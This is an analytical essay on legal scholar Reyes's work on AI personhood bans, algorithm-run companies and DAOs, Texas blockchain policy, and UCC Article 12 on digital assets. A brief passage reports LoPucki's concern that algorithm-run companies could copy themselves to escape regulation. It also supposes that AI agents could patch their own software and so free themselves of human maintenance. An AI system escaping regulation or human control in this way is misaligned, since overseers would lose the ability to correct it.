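Some states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces these laws to Idaho, which enacted the first one in 2022. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, had warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and robot sex workers. The statute says that AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for a longer list of things, including AI.

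Lawmakers in other states have introduced similar bills. A 2023 bill in North Dakota would have denied personhood to corporations as well as AI, but the legislature replaced the ban with a general definition of "person".

The sponsor of Utah's bill said it identified personhood with being human, "and that's it", but corporations in Utah are still legal persons. Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah laws conflict with the leading theories of personhood, under which a legal person need not be human. He also cites Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies that operate through AI. If an Idaho company left every decision to a program, a court might have to decide whether recognizing the company also meant recognizing the AI.

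Other states have taken the opposite approach. As Reyes described in her 2022 post, Wyoming confirmed in 2021 that businesses managed by algorithms could form limited liability companies, and Tennessee passed a law for decentralized organizations in 2022.

Unlike the bans, Reyes's case-by-case approach starts with what a system does and who takes part in it. She opposes naming particular technologies in laws. She would have lawmakers describe an activity and aim for equivalent results however people carry it out, even if the rules have to differ. Under her approach, Amazon's robots would remain property, as they would under a ban, but Metronome could have enough personhood for a customer to sue it.

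A ban is easier to apply than her approach, which would require someone to examine both the code and the way people use it. A software update could also move a business from one category to another. If Metronome's developers gave its users ownership and control, it might move from Limited to Full Personhood, and a court would need to know when that happened. Her categories are useful to a legislature deciding what to regulate, but they would need much clearer boundaries before a judge could use them to decide which rights a business had.

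### AI ethics and catastrophic risk

Reyes does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or on catastrophic risk from AI. None of the articles, essays and book chapters she selected for her curriculum vitae (Reyes 2024) is about either subject. She has worked more on ethics and fairness. In 2023 she chaired the law area of the program committee for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and she has served on SMU's committee on AI research policy. SMU also lists a chapter by her, *An Ethical Stack for AI Systems*, for the forthcoming Cambridge handbook. In February 2026 she returned to blockchain law in *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* (Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes 2026).

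Reyes comes closest to giving a view on catastrophic risk in her response to LoPucki. He argued that companies run by algorithms would lack empathy, could not go to prison and could copy themselves to escape regulation. Reyes doubts that companies beyond all human control will spread soon, because software needs regular updates and patches that may require people. She also warns against making rules for problems that do not exist, and cites his article as an example.

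Her doubt is about the near term, and it has weakened since 2021. An AI agent that can write software might produce some of those patches itself. That would remove one practical obstacle to the companies LoPucki described, but would not show that they would be as dangerous as he feared.

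## Advising lawmakers in Texas and on commercial law

Courts can only fit an organization run by code into existing legal categories, so many of the problems Reyes writes about need a legislature to settle them. She has worked with people who draft laws since 2015, when she began observing a national committee writing a model law for virtual currency businesses. She later led Texas's study of blockchain and advised the committee that revised the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) for digital assets.

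### The Texas work group

Texas lawmakers created the Work Group on Blockchain Matters in 2021, by a final vote of 135 to 10 in the House and unanimously in the Senate. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1576* called for 16 unpaid members and set a deadline of October 31, 2022 for the group to deliver a "master plan for the expansion of the blockchain industry". The law set aside ten seats for members of the public who either knew blockchain or represented an industry that would benefit from it, and none for consumers.

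Governor Greg Abbott appointed Reyes to the Texas Work Group on Blockchain Matters on September 30, 2021 and named her chair, according to *Governor Abbott Appoints Four to Work Group on Blockchain Matters* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2021). She held one of its two seats for universities. The group met monthly, held two public hearings and split into subcommittees, including one on DAOs and one on commercial contracts (Texas Work Group on Blockchain Matters, 2022). It published its 84-page report in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt with an $8 billion shortfall.

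The report's 21 recommendations included changing Texas business law to give DAOs more freedom to form and operate. According to Route Fifty's *State gets ready to capitalize on blockchain* (2022), Reyes said that DAOs aim for more transparency and a "flatter" structure than ordinary companies. That could make their decisions more democratic, but voting power usually depends on how many tokens a member holds, so a few large holders can still control a DAO with thousands of members.

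The group also wanted Texas to amend its commercial code for new technologies and to encourage counties to try blockchain in their land registries. Another proposal concerned digital identity. Reyes gave the example of buying alcohol, where a customer has to show a driver's license full of personal information just to prove their age. A digital credential could confirm the customer's age and reveal nothing else.

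The group's most contested proposal was to exempt bitcoin miners from tax on their electricity if they agreed to cut their power use when the grid was under strain. During a heat wave in July 2022, 15 miners had cut their demand by 1,000 megawatts for several hours. But they already had a financial reason to do so. Riot Blockchain said it earned about $9.5 million in credits in a single month that summer for shutting down at peak times, according to Governing's *Texas Still Wants to Become Nation’s Cryptocurrency Leader*. The report called the tax break a small cost to taxpayers, while a campaigner against Riot's mine in Rockdale complained that mining companies got special treatment as household bills soared.

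Other critics doubted the technology itself. In June 2022, 1,500 computer scientists, engineers and technologists had told lawmakers in an open letter that blockchain was a "solution in search of a problem". Reyes replied that people could "legitimately disagree" about its uses, but that businesses were already building on several of them. Her answer is good evidence that investors saw a market, but weaker evidence that the state should promote one.

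### What Texas enacted

Texas has not enacted the group's proposal on DAOs, though the House has twice passed a bill on the subject. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis H.B. 3768* describes the 2023 version, which would have created a new legal entity called a decentralized unincorporated association. An association would need at least 500 members and a common purpose other than running a business for profit. It could own property and sue in its own name, and its members would not be liable for its debts. It could govern itself through smart contracts and would not have to keep a list of members.

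These terms would have helped some DAOs much more than others. The DAO in the earlier example, with 1,000 token holders and $8 million in unpaid debts, could have registered if it maintained free software for the public, and its members would have owed nothing. An investment fund like The DAO could not have qualified, so its investors would still have risked being treated as partners.

An association could earn profits from a business as long as it paid no dividends, but it could buy back membership interests. Companies often use buybacks to pass profits to shareholders, and an association might have done the same for its token holders.

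The bill also provided that LLC owners could write their company agreement in computer code. Reyes explores this kind of company in her unfinished *Computable LLCs for Regular People*. It is unclear how much her group influenced the bill, since the legislature's analysis does not mention the group.

The bill died in the Senate's business committee, as LegiScan's *TX HB3768* (2023) records. Lawmakers tried again in 2025 with a bill for nonprofit associations, a form that Wyoming had recognized in 2024. It passed the House 118 to 14, but the same Senate committee held a hearing on May 23 and took no vote, according to LegiScan's *TX HB4518* (2025).

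A 2025 bill to update Texas's commercial code with the national amendments that Reyes worked on has fared no better, and LegiPlex (2025) shows no vote on it. Texas had already added its own virtual currency rules to the code in 2021, the second state to do so after Wyoming, according to the law firm Carrington Coleman's *Texas Blockchain Legislative Updates*. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, backed a 2023 bill for a land registry pilot. Its *TBC's Legislative Agenda for the 88th Session* marks another measure as passed, but not that one.

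Lawmakers moved faster on consumer protection after the collapse of FTX, which had mixed its customers' money with its own. Lee Bratcher, a member of the work group and president of the Texas Blockchain Council, said in late 2022 that a bill was being prepared to stop Texas exchanges from doing the same. Texas passed such a law, H.B. 1666, in 2023.

### Wyoming's DAO law

Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs in 2021, without waiting for a study like the one in Texas. On December 10, 2021, Reyes commented on that law before the state's blockchain committee and also spoke to the committee about digital identity.

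Reyes has since criticized the Wyoming law, which allows a smart contract to hold formal management powers in an "algorithmically managed" DAO. In a February 2026 post, she and colleagues object that a smart contract only carries out preset operations when it receives certain data. The manager of an LLC, by contrast, has to use judgment and look after other people's interests. In their view, Wyoming confused making decisions with the software that carries them out.

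Suppose a DAO's program pays a contractor $10,000 on the first of each month, and the contractor stops working in March. A human manager would stop the April payment and perhaps try to recover the March payment. The program will keep paying unless its programmers foresaw the problem or somebody steps in. If the law names the program as the manager, it may be unclear who has the duty to step in.

### Control of digital assets

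Reyes has had more influence through the UCC, because states copy its text into their own laws. She is research director of the technology committee of the Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit whose volunteer commissioners draft model laws for the states. Since August 2018 she has helped the committee decide which technologies need a uniform law.

The commission and the American Law Institute set up a committee in 2019 to revise the UCC for new technology. Reyes was one of its four expert advisors until July 2022. She joined weekly meetings on the definition of "control", the central idea in the new Article 12. The full committee met 18 times over nearly three years, so it is hard to credit any one provision to her.

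Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records", which include bitcoin. A person has control of such a record if they have the power to enjoy substantially all of its benefit, keep others from doing so, and transfer those powers. The Uniform Law Commission's *ULC Testimony in Support of MD SB 154* (2026) compares control to possession of a physical object. The definition does not mention blockchain, so it can cover whatever technology replaces it. Reyes favors the same approach in her own work.

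Control matters when bitcoin secures a loan. Suppose a restaurant owner borrows $50,000 from a bank and offers bitcoin worth $80,000 as security. The bank cannot lock the coins in a vault, because they exist only as entries on a blockchain. Anyone who has the private key, a long secret number, can move them. The owner therefore gives the bank control by sending the coins to an address whose key only the bank holds.

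Suppose the owner had already borrowed $50,000 from another lender, which filed a public notice of its claim to the same coins but never took control of them. The restaurant fails, and the coins sell for $80,000. The bank gets its full $50,000 first because it has control of the coins, and the earlier lender gets the remaining $30,000. The law firm Manatt's *Control Beats Filing*, a guide to New York's version of the amendments, is named after this rule.

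A thief who steals a private key has control of the coins but no right to them. If the thief spends them on a used car, the dealer may keep them. Article 12 protects a person who takes control in good faith, gives value and does not know of anyone else's claim. The victim can still pursue the thief, but not the dealer. The UCC already had a similar rule for cash, since few shops would accept banknotes if they had to investigate where each one had been. Article 12's rule makes bitcoin easier to spend but harder for victims of hacking to recover.

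### The dispute over government digital money

In 2023 some Republican politicians objected that the amendments favored a central bank digital currency, electronic money that a central bank issues to the public. That March, Governor Kristi Noem of South Dakota vetoed a bill to adopt the amendments. She argued that they excluded cryptocurrencies from the definition of money and made it easier for the federal government to introduce its own digital currency.

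Reyes and Andrea Tosato answered the critics in *Barron's* in April 2023, and she spoke to a blockchain group in South Dakota the same month. In a 2024 essay, *Emerging Technology's Unfamiliarity with Commercial Law*, Reyes set out to dispel myths about the amendments and argued that they improved the rules for using bitcoin in commerce.

The UCC's definition of money supports her. It already limited "money" to a medium of exchange that a government had authorized or adopted, so bitcoin did not qualify until El Salvador made it legal tender in 2021. That created a problem for lenders, because the UCC's rules for money assumed cash, which a lender secured a claim to by taking physical possession. No one can physically possess bitcoin. The amendments exclude bitcoin from the definition because it existed before any government adopted it, so lenders and buyers can rely on the new rules for control.

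Noem was right that the amendments provide for electronic money issued by a government. They explain how a lender could take it as security, but they do not authorize anyone to issue it. A state that rejected the amendments would leave its own businesses with older rules for bitcoin and would not stop Congress from authorizing government electronic money.

Despite the objection, 32 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the amendments by March 2026. New York's version took effect in June with some changes to the model text, according to the law firm Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026). Such changes can weaken the main benefit of a uniform code, which is that a lender can expect the same rules in every state. The Uniform Law Commission cited this benefit when it urged Maryland to adopt the whole package instead of Article 12 alone.

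From October 2020 to September 2023, Reyes was an expert member of a working group at UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that develops private law. The group wrote principles on digital assets, which UNIDROIT launched in October 2023. She also joined UNIDROIT's working group on enforcement, which looks at how creditors can collect what they are owed. In June 2023, she testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about uses of blockchain beyond currency.

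### A financing statement that runs as code

Lenders still rely on public filings for most kinds of property, and Reyes has tried to improve that system too. When a bank lends against a bakery's ovens, it files a financing statement that names the bakery and describes the ovens. Other lenders can search the filings before they lend against the same equipment. The statement normally lasts five years, and the bank can renew it only in the last six months. If the bank doesn't renew it, its claim may rank behind those of other lenders.

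Reyes built a smart contract for *Creating Cryptolaw for the Uniform Commercial Code* in Lexon, whose code resembles English. The contract also carries out some of the filing rules, such as tracking when the notice expires. She presented the idea to Wyoming's blockchain committee in November 2020.

The project showed that someone could write a legal form that lawyers can read and computers can run, but not that such a form would reduce mistakes in a working filing office. A program can count five years exactly, but it cannot check whether the bakery still has the ovens or has missed a payment. If the bank's lawyer cancels the wrong notice, the program will cancel it, just as a clerk would. Lexon may also give lawyers false confidence, because a sentence that is clear in English can still run in a way they did not expect.

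### Same words, different meanings

In her *Emerging Technology's Language Wars* studies, Reyes uses corpus linguistics to find where lawyers and engineers misunderstand each other. Researchers can use it to compare how often a term appears in legal and technical writing, which words usually appear near it, and what it means in each passage.

The word "wallet", for example, can mislead lawmakers. A bitcoin wallet holds the keys used to move coins, while the coins are entries on the blockchain. A lawmaker who pictures a leather wallet might write a rule for businesses that "hold" customers' coins and accidentally cover a company that only supplies wallet software.

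In one of the studies, Reyes looked for miscommunication and conflicts over values in discussions of artificial intelligence in criminal justice. The word "bias" could cause both. To a statistician, it can mean a systematic error in a program's predictions, while a defense lawyer may use it to mean unfair treatment of a racial group. A program that predicts rearrests accurately for every group could still treat some defendants unfairly if the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behavior. Agreeing on a definition would not settle whether a judge should use the program.

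The method can therefore show lawmakers that two professions use a word differently, but not which meaning a statute should adopt. It also cannot show by itself that the confusion caused a bad law, since lawmakers may understand a technology and still choose a poor rule.

### Code and legal authority

In *Code is NOT Law*, Reyes, Tosato and the lawyer Andrew Hinkes address a more basic confusion between what software allows and what people have a right to do. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who made the phrase "code is law" famous, meant that software limits people's behavior online, much as markets and social norms do. Some blockchain enthusiasts went further and claimed that code could create enforceable rights by itself.

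Reyes and colleagues reject that claim, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. He argued that a legal system has rules about how people must behave, and further rules for recognizing, changing and applying them. A command is law only if it comes from a source the legal system recognizes, such as a legislature, even if people cannot avoid obeying it. Similarly, a bank's computer may let a customer withdraw money that arrived in the account by mistake, but the customer still has to give it back.

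The paper finds the same confusion among regulators and in court. It says the Securities and Exchange Commission spent years judging tokens by their technical design when the agency should have looked at the agreements under which people sold them. In a criminal case, two brothers argued that their conduct was lawful because Ethereum's software permitted it. The paper attributes the resulting mistrial to the jury's confusion over that question, but this is a guess, since a deadlocked jury gives no reasons. The paper also wrongly treats the early ruling in the bZx case as a final decision that the DAO's members were partners.

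They describe two ways that code can gain legal force. A legislature can attach legal consequences to something the code does, as Article 12 does with control. People can also write code into a contract, a trust or a company's governing documents. In both cases, the code's authority comes from the law, and a court can still override what the program did.

Wyoming's DAO law is a difficult example for this theory. The statute gave smart contracts a legal role, which looks like the first of the two methods, but the paper's objection is that software cannot do the job Wyoming gave it. A defender of the law could reply that some states, including Delaware, already let an LLC's owners waive most of a manager's duties. A manager may have little left to judge if the owners want a company that simply follows a program.

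The article is consistent with Reyes's main argument in *Conceptualizing Cryptolaw* (2017), because a law that code only delivers still gets its authority from the legal system. Her Lexon form works the same way, because the UCC gives a financing statement its legal effect.

The two articles differ mainly in emphasis. The earlier one stressed the benefits of code, while the later one is mostly about what goes wrong when people trust it too much. If a faulty program deleted a bank's notice a year early, and another lender then made a loan because the record looked clear, a court would have to decide which lender has priority. The savings from automating the law shrink as courts have to correct the program more often.

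The 2026 article conflicts more directly with Reyes's 2019 proposal that smart contracts could serve as the Plantoid's trustee. If she and her coauthors are right that software cannot do a manager's job in Wyoming, it cannot do a trustee's job either. The Plantoid would need a human trustee, who could leave routine payments to the program but would have to intervene when it went wrong.
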